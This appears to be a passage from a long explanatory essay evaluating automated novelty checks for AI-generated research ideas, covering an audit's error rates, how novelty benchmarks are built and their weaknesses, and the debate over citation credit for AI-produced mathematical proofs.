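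Each check evaluated every disguise twice, first with the source in a pool of up to 20 papers and then with the source removed. The proposal is the same both times, but it counts as a known idea only when the source is in the pool. Liu and colleagues call the difference between the two rejection rates the pool flip. For example, the AI Scientist's check rejected all 380 disguises with the source present and 91 without it, so its pool flip is (380 − 91)/380, or 0.76. The check rejected those 91 disguises with or without the source, so those rejections can't have depended on finding it.

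The 400 later-realised ideas come from the 407 mentioned above, which matched later papers but not earlier ones. These ideas have larger pools, with a median of 174 papers.

### Strict checks reject almost everything

Sonnet 4.6 was the judge for every check in the table except AutoResearchClaw's, which doesn't use a language model.

| Check | Disguises caught (of 380) | Rejected with the source removed (of 380) | Later-realised ideas rejected | J | Pool flip |
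|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8% | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Stanford filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0% | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% | −0.10 | 0.21 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OpenNovelty-style check | 379 | 38 | 11.5% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
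| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% | 0.95 | 0.92 |

ClaimNov is Liu and colleagues' own check. They also wrote the pass-or-fail rules for ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and the second version of the AI Scientist, which had no usable ones. ScholarEval's row of zeros is therefore a little unfair. With the cut-off that best suits these data, it would have caught 359 disguises and rejected 29.5% of the later-realised ideas. The OpenNovelty-style check imitates *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that compares a paper's contributions with earlier work one by one. Its developers ran it on more than 500 conference submissions.

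AutoResearchClaw's word count caught 90% of the most lightly disguised cases and none of the more heavily disguised ones. Turnitin failed in the same way in Gupta and Pruthi's study.

The Stanford filter hardly distinguishes known ideas from new ones in this test. One reason is that it compares each idea with five papers and rejects the idea if the model labels any of them as the same work. If the model applied that label wrongly in 5% of comparisons and its errors were independent, the filter would reject 23% of new ideas. To reject 96% of them, the model would have to be wrong in almost half of its comparisons, so it must have been labeling papers as the same work when they were only closely related.

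Yet Gupta and Pruthi found that this filter discarded only about 1% of proposals in ordinary use, and Beel and colleagues found that the AI Scientist labeled all 12 ideas in their test as novel, including well-known techniques. Both earlier studies used older models and live searches of Semantic Scholar. In the audit, a newer model read papers from a small pool of closely related work, which always included the right paper in the known cases. The same rule can therefore be far too lenient or far too strict depending on the model and search engine, so the audit's error rates may not apply to these systems as people normally run them.

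A check can also reject a copy for the wrong reason. The AI Scientist's check cited the true source for only 292 of the 380 disguises, even though Liu and colleagues allowed it up to three citations. For the other 88, a researcher who looked up the cited papers wouldn't have found the original. CoI-Agent cited the source for 362 of the 368 disguises it caught, and ClaimNov for 366 of 367.

CoI-Agent raises few false alarms, probably in part because it defines a copy narrowly. A model that looks for near-identical work is less likely to reject an idea that merely builds on an earlier paper. CoI-Agent still caught 93% of the most heavily disguised copies, about the same as ClaimNov's 92%, even though a narrow definition could make such copies harder to catch.

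### How ClaimNov scores an idea

ClaimNov judges the parts of a proposal separately before it judges the whole. It works in five stages.

1. A small model, GPT-4o mini, extracts the proposal's main claims, usually two or three. It labels each as a problem, a method, a result or a resource such as a dataset.
2. For each claim, the software finds the claims of the same type in the pool that are closest in meaning. It takes at most one per paper, and looks for at least ten.
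3. GPT-4o mini rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully covered). The software converts these ratings to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
4. The software combines the ratings into a novelty score for each claim and for the whole proposal.
5. A stronger model, Sonnet 4.6, reads the claims with their closest matches and ratings, together with the abstracts of up to eight of the matching papers. It decides whether any one paper already does substantially what the proposal describes.

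In the fourth stage, the software sorts the converted ratings from highest to lowest, e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, and gives each one half the weight of the one before:

coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

A claim's novelty is 1 minus its coverage. Suppose a claim has three matches, rated 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The numerator of its coverage is 0.75 + 0.125 + 0 = 0.875 and the denominator is 1.75, so its coverage and novelty are both 0.5.

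The proposal's score is a weighted average of its claims' novelty, with weights of 0.4 for a problem, 0.3 for a result, 0.2 for a method and 0.1 for a resource. If a proposal has only a problem claim with a novelty of 0.5 and a method claim with a novelty of 0.8, it scores (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8)/0.6 = 0.6.

This formula can give a novelty score of about 0.5 to a claim that is already in print. This happens when one earlier paper covers the claim completely and the other nine matches are unrelated, which makes the coverage about 1/2. The formula gives a low score only when several papers cover the claim.

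In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a heavily disguised copy of a reinforcement learning paper scored 0.52 with its source in the pool, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have passed it. The judge rejected it anyway and named the source, because the source covered three of the copy's four claims almost completely. The verdict therefore depends more on the list of matches than on the score. When Liu and colleagues replaced the judge with a fixed rule, they had to make the rule also reject any paper with a claim rated 4 or 5. This version caught 349 disguises, with a false-alarm rate of 1.8%.

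The list of matches also makes the judge less likely to reject new work. When the same judge read only the eight nearest abstracts, it caught 373 disguises instead of 367, but its false-alarm rate rose from 1.5% to 11.8%. Another variant rejected a proposal whenever a paper had established one of the proposal's central claims. It caught all 380 disguises but also rejected 56.8% of the later-realised ideas, because good research usually includes something already known.

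### Is ClaimNov better than CoI-Agent?

We can't tell from these data whether ClaimNov performs better than CoI-Agent. Their false-alarm rates, 1.5% for ClaimNov and 3.8% for CoI-Agent, correspond to 6 and 15 of the 400 ideas. But the ideas are not independent tests, because they derive from just 26 starting papers and ideas from the same paper tend to resemble each other. Fourteen of CoI-Agent's 15 false alarms came from a single starting paper, as did four of ClaimNov's six. Once Liu and colleagues allow for this grouping, ClaimNov's advantage in J is 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.11.

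The order of CoI-Agent and ClaimNov reverses with different labels. On the 305 ideas that OpenAI's GPT-5 also judged to be new, CoI-Agent had no false alarms, while ClaimNov had a false-alarm rate of 1.3%. The AI Scientist's check still rejected 42.6% of these ideas and the Stanford filter 95.1%, so the gap between these two strict checks and the other two doesn't depend on which model did the labelling.

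Liu and colleagues point out that ClaimNov's final judgment costs $0.010, compared with $0.039 for CoI-Agent's check. But ClaimNov must also rate every pair of claims, which costs more as the pool of papers grows. In a small trial with pools of about 180 papers, ClaimNov cost $0.087 per finished idea and CoI-Agent cost $0.047.

### Proposals that are partly old

ClaimNov has a clearer advantage on proposals that mix old and new contributions. When a known contribution was added to each of the 100 new ideas, ClaimNov passed 91 of them, CoI-Agent passed 76, the AI Scientist's check passed 18 and the Stanford filter passed none.

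Results were similar for the papers with a disputed contribution. The AI Scientist's check rejected 53% of the papers that the conference had accepted and 40% of those it had turned down. CoI-Agent rejected 10% of the accepted papers, and ClaimNov rejected 3%.

ClaimNov is much worse at identifying where the old part came from. The right source was its top match for only 25 of the 100 spliced proposals. A standard keyword ranking of the pool put the right source first for 74, probably because the spliced text describes the borrowed contribution explicitly. For 21% of the disputed papers, ClaimNov's top match was the paper the reviewer had in mind. Picking the paper closest in meaning to the whole proposal was right for 37%. Running an ordinary search alongside ClaimNov would help developers who want to credit prior work as well as filter ideas.

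Some of the failures on disputed papers result from labeling errors. Annotators who examined 100 of the disputes found that the reviewer was questioning the paper's novelty in 59, that the software had identified the right earlier paper in 67, and that both were true in only 40.

### What the error rates mean for 1,000 ideas

Suppose a research agent produces 1,000 ideas, of which 200 are already known and 800 are new. If the audit's rates applied, the checks would make the following errors.

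| Check | Known ideas passed (of 200) | New ideas discarded (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford filter | 0 | 768 |
| AI Scientist | 0 | 414 |
| CoI-Agent | 6 | 30 |
| ClaimNov | 7 | 12 |

The AI Scientist's check would reject 614 ideas, 414 of them new. Its rejections would include the six or seven known ideas that the last two checks let through. Lu and colleagues estimate that turning an idea into a paper costs less than $15, so seven wasted papers would cost about $100 in computing. Saving that amount isn't worth losing 414 new ideas, unless the known ideas would also take up a lot of researchers' time or lead to a false novelty claim.

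The results for known ideas probably overstate how well the checks work, though, because the test cases were deliberate copies. A disguised paper matches its source in every important contribution. When a model comes up with a known idea by itself, its proposal usually differs from the earlier paper in some details, and a judge can mistake those details for novelty.

Liu and colleagues tested ClaimNov on such cases, using 407 of the 3,000 generated ideas. A model had matched each one to a single earlier paper that seemed to do the same thing. (These are not the 407 ideas that later papers realised.) ClaimNov rejected only 18% of these matched ideas, while the same judge without the claim analysis rejected 55%. If ClaimNov caught 18% of the 200 known ideas in our example, about 165 would get through and make up 17% of the ideas that passed, only slightly less than the 20% before the check.

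The labels for these ideas are rough, and some of the ideas were probably new. Annotators checked 15 of them and agreed that nine were already known. An earlier setting of ClaimNov had rejected one of those nine, while the judge without the claim analysis had rejected seven, along with three of the six that the annotators considered new. Nine ideas are far too few to give a reliable rate, but both results suggest that ClaimNov avoids false alarms partly by missing ordinary known ideas.

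### Can we trust the labels and the pools?

Annotators also compared 45 of the later-realised ideas with the 20 most similar earlier papers for each, and judged that 17 had already been done. The sample deliberately included doubtful cases. After correcting for that, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the 400 ideas were new relative to the pool, so some of the "false alarms" may have been correct rejections.

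| Check | Rejected, of 28 confirmed as new | Rejected, of 17 judged already done |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford filter | 24 | 17 |
| AI Scientist | 11 | 11 |
| CoI-Agent | 0 | 2 |
| ClaimNov | 2 | 0 |

The AI Scientist's check looks somewhat better on these labels than in the main results, since it rejected 65% of the old ideas and 39% of the new ones. CoI-Agent and ClaimNov passed nearly every idea. But only one person labelled each idea, and experts often disagree about such cases.

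The small pools also make the task easier. Liu and colleagues enlarged the pools for 40 of the source papers from 20 to about 200 papers. When the proposals were most heavily disguised, ClaimNov caught 28 of the 40 in the larger pools, down from 35 in the smaller ones. CoI-Agent caught 35 in the larger pools, but it also rejected eight of the same proposals when the source was missing, compared with one for ClaimNov. A real literature search covers millions of papers and may not include the source, so we should expect catch rates to be lower still.

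Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and judged the disguises and the new ideas. Models may treat their own writing differently from other text, so Liu and colleagues repeated the test with two weaker judges from other companies. ClaimNov's J fell to 0.83 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 0.81 with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. With gpt-oss-120b, the judge that read only abstracts scored slightly higher, at 0.86, because ClaimNov missed more copies.

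ClaimNov's developers also designed the test and used some of its items to choose ClaimNov's settings. Without those items, the catch rate is 96.5% and the false-alarm rate is 0.7%, barely different from the full results. All the proposals concern AI research, and ClaimNov's weights reflect the developers' view of what matters there. In mathematics, for example, it would make little sense to give a new problem twice the weight of a new method without testing that choice first.

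The audit also tests each idea once, whereas CoI-Agent keeps generating ideas until one passes. A known idea might therefore be checked several times, worded differently each time. If a check caught 97% of copies and its errors were independent, a known idea checked in four versions would have an 11% chance of passing, compared with 3% for a single version. Liu and colleagues tried such a loop with 40 ideas per check, but ClaimNov rejected only three of the first ideas and CoI-Agent rejected one, too few to show how repeated rejection affects the ideas that finally pass.

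## How should judgments of novelty be tested?

To count a novelty check's errors, testers need ideas whose novelty they already know. Liu and colleagues got theirs by disguising published papers and by matching a model's proposals to papers published later. Others have used reviewers' opinions or unsolved problems. Tests built from these sources measure different things, and a system can do well on several of them without being able to tell whether an idea is already known.

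### Reviewers' opinions

Many machine-learning conferences publish their peer reviews, so these are easy to collect in bulk. *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,684 papers from a 2023 conference on language technology and the reviewers' remarks on their novelty. A model receives the sentences from a paper's introduction that describe its contributions, and writes its own positive, neutral and negative remarks about them. Software then scores these remarks on four dimensions. The table includes the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the stronger models, when given no examples to imitate.

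| Dimension | What the software measures | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely the remarks match the introduction's sentences | 3.70 out of 5 |
| Correctness | How closely the mix of positive, neutral and negative remarks matches the reviewers' mix | 0.70 out of 1 |
| Coverage | The share of the reviewers' points for which the model made a similar one | 0.23 out of 1 |
| Clarity | Whether the sentences use the introduction's keywords, are long enough and read fluently | 0.66 out of 1 |

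None of these scores measures whether the paper was new. "Correctness" compares only tone. If 60% of the reviewers' remarks were positive, 20% neutral and 20% negative, a model that wrote the same mix about the wrong contributions would get a perfect score. Human reviewers got 2.79 for relevance, lower than any of the 11 general-purpose models, because they rarely repeat what the introduction says. A reviewer who wrote just that a 1984 theorem already covers the result would also score badly.

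Four experts checked the scoring by choosing the better of two model-written evaluations. They agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but this doesn't show how well people agree about novelty.

Da Silva, Yan and colleagues (2025) used reviewers' scores instead of their words to test *GraphMind*, a tool that helps reviewers compare a paper with related work. They counted papers with a median originality score of 4 or 5 as novel and those with 1 to 3 as not novel. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the tool matched this label for 74% of papers. The same model, given only the title and abstract, matched it for 53%. It correctly labelled 92% of the novel papers, but the published figures imply that it also labelled about 86% of the others as novel.

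The label is a poor guide to whether work is already known. In the scoring guide, a 3 means "a notable extension of prior approaches", and only a 1 means that others have already done significant portions of the work. A modest but real advance therefore counts as "not novel". The score is also meant to reflect how exciting the research is. The share of papers labelled novel fell from 84% in 2022 to 50% in 2025, probably because reviewers' standards or the review forms changed, since research is unlikely to have become that much less original in three years.

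Shahid and colleagues wrote more precise criteria. Two of them had first read the most relevant papers their software found and labelled 51 ideas as novel, moderately novel or not novel. Their agreement was moderate, with a score of 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two people. They had sometimes relied on other papers they knew, and the middle category was vague.

They then dropped that category and judged another set of 51 ideas, some of them from the first round, using only the supplied papers. An idea now counted as novel if it differed from every one of them in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation. A new combination of these three, or a new field of application, also counted. The two experts agreed on 43 of the 51 ideas, or 84%. They would have agreed on about half by chance, so kappa was 0.68. In four of the eight disagreements, one expert had missed a detail in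 a paper.

The stricter procedure improved agreement only slightly, and it redefined "novel" as different from a short list of papers. An idea whose source wasn't on the list would be labelled novel even if both experts knew the source. An old method with a new kind of evaluation would also be labelled novel.

Language models tend to rate novelty more leniently than people do. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, gave models 1,381 ideas with related papers and asked for a rating from 1 to 5. The models were off by about one point on average and rarely answered "not novel". On the same ideas, *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that six models avoided both ends of the scale. The small average error is therefore weak evidence that the models judge novelty well, because a model that always answered 3 would never be off by more than two points but would never identify a known idea.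 The gap between models and people can be larger for ideas that models write. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that model judges rated model-written research questions as highly novel, while human experts sharply disagreed.

A judge's answer can also depend on how the tester phrases the question. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of ideas, one from a paper that reviewers had praised as original and one from a paper whose originality they had disputed. Telling the judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs and shift its accuracy by over 50 percentage points. The same change made one model more accurate and another less accurate. The changed verdicts are a problem even if the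 reviewers were wrong, because opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

### Is it novelty or quality?

Sternlicht and colleagues counted a paper as novel only if it was also accepted and ranked in the top tenth of its research area by average rating. The less novel papers had to be rejected and rank in the bottom tenth. A judge could therefore do well by picking the better paper.

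*An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) shows that this problem is real. Liu and Zhai, who also worked on the October audit, selected 200 papers from ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Half had the highest ratings for technical novelty and half had the lowest, and each paper's reviewers largely agreed. The conference had accepted 88 of the 100 papers rated highest and one of the 100 rated lowest.

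Of eight automated measures, only RAG-Novelty followed the reviewers' ratings closely, with a rank correlation of 0.69. No other measure exceeded 0.18. RAG-Novelty looks up similar papers and has a language model rate the paper from 1 to 10. Liu and Zhai then replaced the information about similar papers with what was retrieved for a different, randomly chosen paper. The correlation fell only to 0.68. The model was evidently basing its ratings on the title and abstract and making little use of the information about prior work.

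Liu and Zhai also report that the correlation disappears among accepted papers. This is weaker evidence than the swapped information, because 88 of the 89 accepted papers came from the high-novelty group, which left little variation to explain. Original papers may well be better on average, but agreement with reviewers can't show whether a system is good at checking novelty or at judging abstracts.

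### Changing the prior work

Liu and Zhai's benchmark avoids ratings. They keep the paper the same, change the reference pool and see whether the novelty score moves in the right direction. If s(P, C) is the score of paper P against pool C, then adding a copy of P to the pool should lower it:

s(P, C ∪ {P}) < s(P, C).

Other tests add a paraphrase of the paper to the pool, or insert some of its claims into other papers there. The novelty score should rise if less relevant papers, such as those from a distant field, replace the pool. It should fall if the pool comes from a later period, because more of the paper's ideas will have appeared by then.

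Liu and Zhai ran the tests on 100 papers from each of ten topics in AI research. The table shows how often five of the measures moved in the right direction. An unchanged score counts as a failure.

| Change to the pool | Nearest distance | NovaScore | AI Scientist | RAG-Novelty | AutoResearchClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy added | 100% | 73% | 70% | 28% | 100% |
| Paraphrase added | 99% | 49% | 73% | 26% | 60% |
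| A quarter of the paper's claims added | 66% | 43% | 50% | 24% | 2% |
| Distant field substituted | 100% | 46% | 89% | 29% | 3% |
| Papers it cites removed | 59% | 38% | 64% | 23% | 3% |
| Later papers substituted for the newest earlier ones | 42% | 31% | 40% | 17% | 2% |

Nearest distance measures how far the paper's title and abstract are in meaning from their closest match in the pool, and it takes little compute. An exact copy is at distance zero, so this measure can hardly fail the first test. It also beat the language-model systems on most of the other tests. NovaScore uses a language model to split a paper into claims and look for each one in the pool. Liu and Zhai ran the AI Scientist's check on only three topics, and used the model's probability of answering "novel" instead of its final verdict.

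Many of the failures were ties. When an exact copy entered the pool, RAG-Novelty's score stayed the same for 53% of papers, fell for 28% and rose for 19%.

Language models did much better when they compared contributions one at a time and had to cite evidence. Liu and Zhai tested OpenNovelty, which works this way, on 100 papers from two topics. It identified every exact copy, at least 96% of paraphrases, and 76% to 78% of the cases where the paper's claims were scattered across the pool. It wrongly flagged none of the 99 controls. But it used about half a million tokens per paper, so they didn't test it more widely.

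The test with later papers was the hardest. A paper should look less new when compared with later research that has absorbed its contribution, but no measure reliably scored it lower. The test itself may be part of the reason, since the later papers covered a median of only 232 days and included work citing the tested paper in just 22% of cases. Even in those cases, nearest distance was right only 48% of the time.

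Liu and Zhai call this test "subsumption", but it doesn't involve a general theorem that covers a special case. None of their tests adds such a theorem to the pool, so the results don't show whether a check would have found the 1984 answer to Erdős problem 515.

A score that moves in the right direction may still be useless for decisions. Adding a quarter of a paper's claims to the pool lowered the average nearest distance from 0.230 to 0.211, but the test doesn't show whether a check should reject the paper at that point. Copies are also easier to detect than real prior work. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier one. Adding the named paper to the pool lowered the nearest distance in only 25% of cases. In the rest, some other paper was already at least as close, so the score didn't change. NovaScore moved in the right and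 wrong directions equally often, 47 times each.

Some of these 197 cases may be mislabelled. A language model checked 50 and judged that 86% were genuine disputes with the right earlier paper. But when annotators checked the similar collection of disputes in the October audit, only 40% met both conditions.

### Hiding later papers

Testers can also use material that appeared after a model's training data ended. Sternlicht and colleagues chose judge models whose training data ended before the submission deadline for ICLR 2026. The conference released the reviews on 12 November 2025, about two months after the deadline. Even if a model's training data included an early version of a paper, it couldn't have included the reviews.

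Tests like this don't stay valid for long. The training data of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main judge in the October audit, extends past that date and may include those reviews. Future models will also have been trained on the papers that the audit used.

A newer judge could then score worse because it was trained on more papers. If it could recall the source of a disguised paper, it would reject the disguised version even after testers removed the source from the pool, and the test would count this as a false alarm. It would also reject proposals that matched later papers in its training data.

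Testers therefore have to keep replacing the material. Sternlicht and colleagues built their software so that others can run it on each new conference. A new set may be easier or harder than the last, so testers should also run the older models on it. Those models can't have been trained on the new papers either, so any change in their scores would show how much the difficulty had changed.

### Problems that nobody has solved

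If a problem is open, a correct solution has to be new. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures selected from the open problems on Bloom's site. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. In extra attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more.

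The test works only if the problems were really open. Adamczewski and Bloom write that no proof of any of the 68 conjectures was known as of August 2026. Bloom chose problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, and most of them have received much attention in recent decades. A forgotten solution is therefore much less likely than for a typical problem on the site. But the judgment that the problems were open still relies on one expert's knowledge, and First Proof's organisers missed earlier work on questions from their own research.

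Adamczewski and Bloom also plan for problems that get solved. Testers can leave out any conjecture solved before a new model's training data ended, and compare all the models on the rest. Astra's five solutions already reduce the set to 63 for future models.

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents 113 problems, including ten with known solutions for comparison. AI agents searched the web for candidate problems, and experts narrowed down the list. Programs check the answers, and models have found six answers that the researchers consider new.

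It is less certain that people had tried to solve all of these problems. One asks for an exact formula for an integral, roughly 1.77425, from a 2024 paper that didn't provide one. GPT-5.4 Pro found that it equals

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is the gamma function. The formula may well be new, but its absence from one recent paper doesn't show that anyone had looked for it.

Other problems in the set ask for an improvement on the best published value, so testers need the right value to judge whether a result is new. If they had taken 49 multiplications as the record for 4×4 matrices, they would have counted AlphaEvolve's 48 as new, despite Kaporin's earlier scheme.

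Both sets measure whether a system can produce a new result, not whether it can recognise that a result is new. Neither requires the system to say whether its solution was already known or which earlier ideas it used. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that even a famous problem may need only a small change to existing methods. Even deciding whether two new proofs differ from each other is hard. Astra disproved problem 74 six times, and after a first look Adamczewski and Bloom think the disproofs contain three distinct arguments.

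First Proof's second round came closer to testing judgments about prior work. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, its 30 referees assessed 39 submissions for novelty, accuracy of citations, and correctness of proofs. Such refereeing takes a lot of expert time, and someone has to repeat it for every new system.

### What a sound test would include

The known ideas in a test should include results that were actually mistaken for new ones, as well as disguised copies. Testers could use withdrawn preprints whose notices name the earlier work, and Erdős problems whose earlier solutions were found after an AI had solved them. Some of the known results should be special cases of more general theorems, with a Lean proof that the old theorem implies the new one. None of the tests described here includes a special case with such a proof.

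For the new ideas, testers could use papers published after the judge's training data ended, and have experts search for earlier sources. Human experts should judge the same material as the AI systems, because none of these tests measures how often people make each kind of error.

Testers should run each known idea twice, once with its source available and once without, and report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. They should also report how often the check identifies the right source or another paper that contains the idea. The October audit already does all this, but only for AI research and with fixed reference pools.

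Testers should then repeat the test with an open search, since a system that judges well may still fail to find the source. Shahid and colleagues did test their full system with a live search, but only on ideas that were already known. None of these tests removes the source from an open search, which would be difficult. Testers would have to block every version of the paper and any later paper that describes it, and the model might still have learned about it in training.

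Each check should also state how likely it is that an idea is already known. If it gives a probability of 80% to 100 ideas, about 80 of them should turn out to be known. A standard way to score a single answer is the penalty

(q − y)²,

where q is the stated probability and y is 1 for a known idea and 0 for a new one. Giving a new idea a 90% chance of being known costs 0.81, while giving it 60% costs 0.36. GraphMind already shows its users a novelty percentage, which it gets by averaging repeated predictions. But da Silva and colleagues report only how often its yes-or-no labels were right, and none of the other tests compares stated confidence with outcomes either. Since someone may later find an earlier source for a supposedly new idea, testers would have to correct the answers and recalculate the scores from time to time.

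Sternlicht and colleagues' results are a good reason to repeat the whole test with several sensible versions of the instructions. If the verdicts change, a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how well the check will work for someone who phrases the question differently.

Finally, a test should include a realistic proportion of known ideas. The chance that an idea is known even though a check passed it depends on what share of the ideas were known to begin with, as it does after an empty search. That share was much lower in Gupta and Pruthi's AI-written documents than among Aletheia's solutions to Erdős problems, and we can't predict another system's share from either small sample. To estimate that share, testers would have to take a random sample of the system's actual output and have experts search for the sources, but none of these tests has set its proportions this way.

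## Who deserves credit, and when is a missing citation misconduct?

Mistakes about novelty hurt people partly because science gives most of its credit to whoever was first. Robert Merton, the sociologist who studied repeated discoveries, explained this custom in a 1957 paper, *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*. Scientists have to publish a discovery to get credit for it, and then anyone may use it for free. Scientists keep only the recognition that the discovery was theirs. Merton therefore didn't think priority fights were mainly about vanity. Even bystanders with nothing to gain join in, because they think somebody has broken one of the profession's rules.

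Crediting whoever was first also has practical advantages. A date is easier to check than effort or talent, and the reward gives people a reason to publish instead of keeping results to themselves. A language model will work on a problem without a reward, but the people whose ideas it uses should get credit, since they may otherwise stop sharing them.

A missing citation can do harm even when nobody has stolen anything, because citations are also useful to readers who don't care who was first. A reader can follow a citation to a fuller explanation, or check that an earlier theorem proves what the new paper needs. For example, a reader puzzled by the Mellin step in OpenAI's sphere-packing proof would have learned more from Cohn and Miller's 2016 paper than from the textbook formula that OpenAI cited. And if somebody finds a mistake in an old theorem, they can use citations to find the later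 results that depend on it.

### What the two sides are arguing about

People who argue about credit for AI results are often answering different questions. Miller's complaint is about credit for earlier work. He told Scientific American that OpenAI was deliberately "running roughshod over the work of others", and that the omissions looked systematic and pointed to research misconduct.

There isn't much of a pattern of omissions here. The magazine reported missing credit in only two of the ten results, and in the non-sofic case the manuscript named its main sources. A pattern would be much stronger evidence than a single omission, which could be an accident. "Deliberate" also fits badly with Miller's preferred explanation, that OpenAI could no longer trace what its model had absorbed. He may mean, more plausibly, that OpenAI deliberately published without looking harder.

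Fournier-Facio believes that OpenAI's mathematicians acted in good faith and that the company's publicity was to blame. This is convincing for the non-sofic group, but it can't explain the sphere-packing case, where the manuscript itself lacked the citation.

OpenAI has mostly addressed who should get credit for the new part of a result. In its August announcement, it argued that attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced, and that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system would misrepresent that. The company took responsibility for the proofs' correctness but didn't mention responsibility for citations. Its principle seems to require taking responsibility for citations too, because an honest account of how Astra produced a proof would include the papers it drew on, as far as anyone can identify them.

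The Google DeepMind researchers who built Aletheia think people should write the papers even when a model supplied the mathematics, because only people can take responsibility for the attributions. A model can't reply to Miller's complaint or lose its reputation over it. This is compatible with OpenAI's principle, since human authors can state that a model found the proof and still take responsibility for the references.

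András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, puts the growth of public knowledge first. In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), an essay on the site Proofs and Prompts, he asks us to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure in weeks with AI but refuse because they value the slow process of running experiments. He argues that if mathematical problems matter to the public, anyone who wants to keep AI away from them should explain how that would benefit the public.

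Juhász wants to keep the debate about competition separate from the one about attribution, and he says explicitly that he isn't excusing OpenAI's alleged failures to cite. But he thinks mathematicians steal each other's ideas more often than they admit, and he hesitates to discuss his own projects. He notes that sometimes the thief has forgotten hearing the idea. Because human researchers also take ideas without credit, there is good reason to judge them and AI companies by the same standard, but not to lower it.

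### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have set out their expectations in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), dated 2 June. It grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

The declaration ties credit to responsibility, because the authors who take credit for a result also have to answer for it. Its working group objects that models trained on published mathematics often fail to cite the work they draw on. It makes these recommendations, among others:

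- Authors should disclose the automated tools they used.
- Human authors alone should be responsible for the correctness of the results and for complete and accurate citations to relevant prior work.
- Credit should go to people and not to automated systems.
- Because these tools are known to attribute ideas badly, authors should actively look for the sources that made a result possible. If they can't give a satisfactory attribution, they should say so in the paper.

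The second recommendation applies to the sphere-packing case only if Cohn and Miller's paper helped make the result possible. That depends on what Astra learned from the paper, which outsiders can't establish. But the paper was relevant prior work even if Astra learned nothing from it, so OpenAI fell short of the declaration's fourth recommendation.

The working group also anticipated Fournier-Facio's complaint, warning that press releases and blog posts announcing results tend to overemphasise the automated tools and undervalue the human work behind them. It asks collaborations between mathematicians and companies to meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of each other, but it has no way to enforce this. In September, Tao announced another joint declaration on mathematics and AI, by 25 Fields Medallists.

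### Is a missing citation plagiarism?

The United States formally defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Plagiarism is the "appropriation of another person's ideas, processes, results, or words" without appropriate credit. The current version of these definitions for health research is in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which applies to allegations that institutions receive from January 2026 onwards. The wording goes back to a government-wide policy from 2000, so other US agencies use similar definitions.

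A finding of misconduct has three further requirements:

- The conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the research community.
- The person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
- The evidence shows that the allegation is more likely true than not.

Honest errors and differences of opinion are not misconduct.

This rule applies only to biomedical and behavioural research connected with Public Health Service funding, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's August papers. Even where it applies, the accused is always an individual, and the institution is mainly responsible for investigating. Miller therefore can't use it to force an outside investigation of OpenAI, but we can still use its definition to test the charge.

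"Appropriation" means taking the idea. If Astra worked out the Mellin step from the textbook formula, OpenAI took nothing from Cohn and Miller, and the missing citation is poor scholarship rather than plagiarism. The similarity between the two passages doesn't settle whether Astra did this. The definition also excludes limited use of near-identical phrases to describe a common method, and applying a standard transform may well fall under that exclusion.

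HHS also excludes "authorship or credit disputes" from plagiarism. OpenAI could argue that Miller's complaint is such a dispute, but HHS's example is a dispute between former collaborators, and Miller never worked with OpenAI on the proof. The exclusion can't cover every argument about credit, because then almost nothing would count as plagiarism.

It would also be hard to show a significant departure from accepted practice. Mathematicians often miss relevant papers, and the usual response is an email asking them to add a citation. One missing reference in a manuscript of nearly 250 pages probably isn't enough, but a long series of them might be, so it matters whether Miller is right that the omissions are systematic.

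Thom's suspicion that OpenAI used his private conversations would be more serious if true. The definition covers unpublished ideas too. HHS also treats it as evidence of misconduct when an accused person claims to have the relevant research records but refuses to provide them. In a case under this rule, OpenAI's one-line denial might not have been enough, although it's unclear whether training data would count as research records.

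### Is it reckless to publish without a search?

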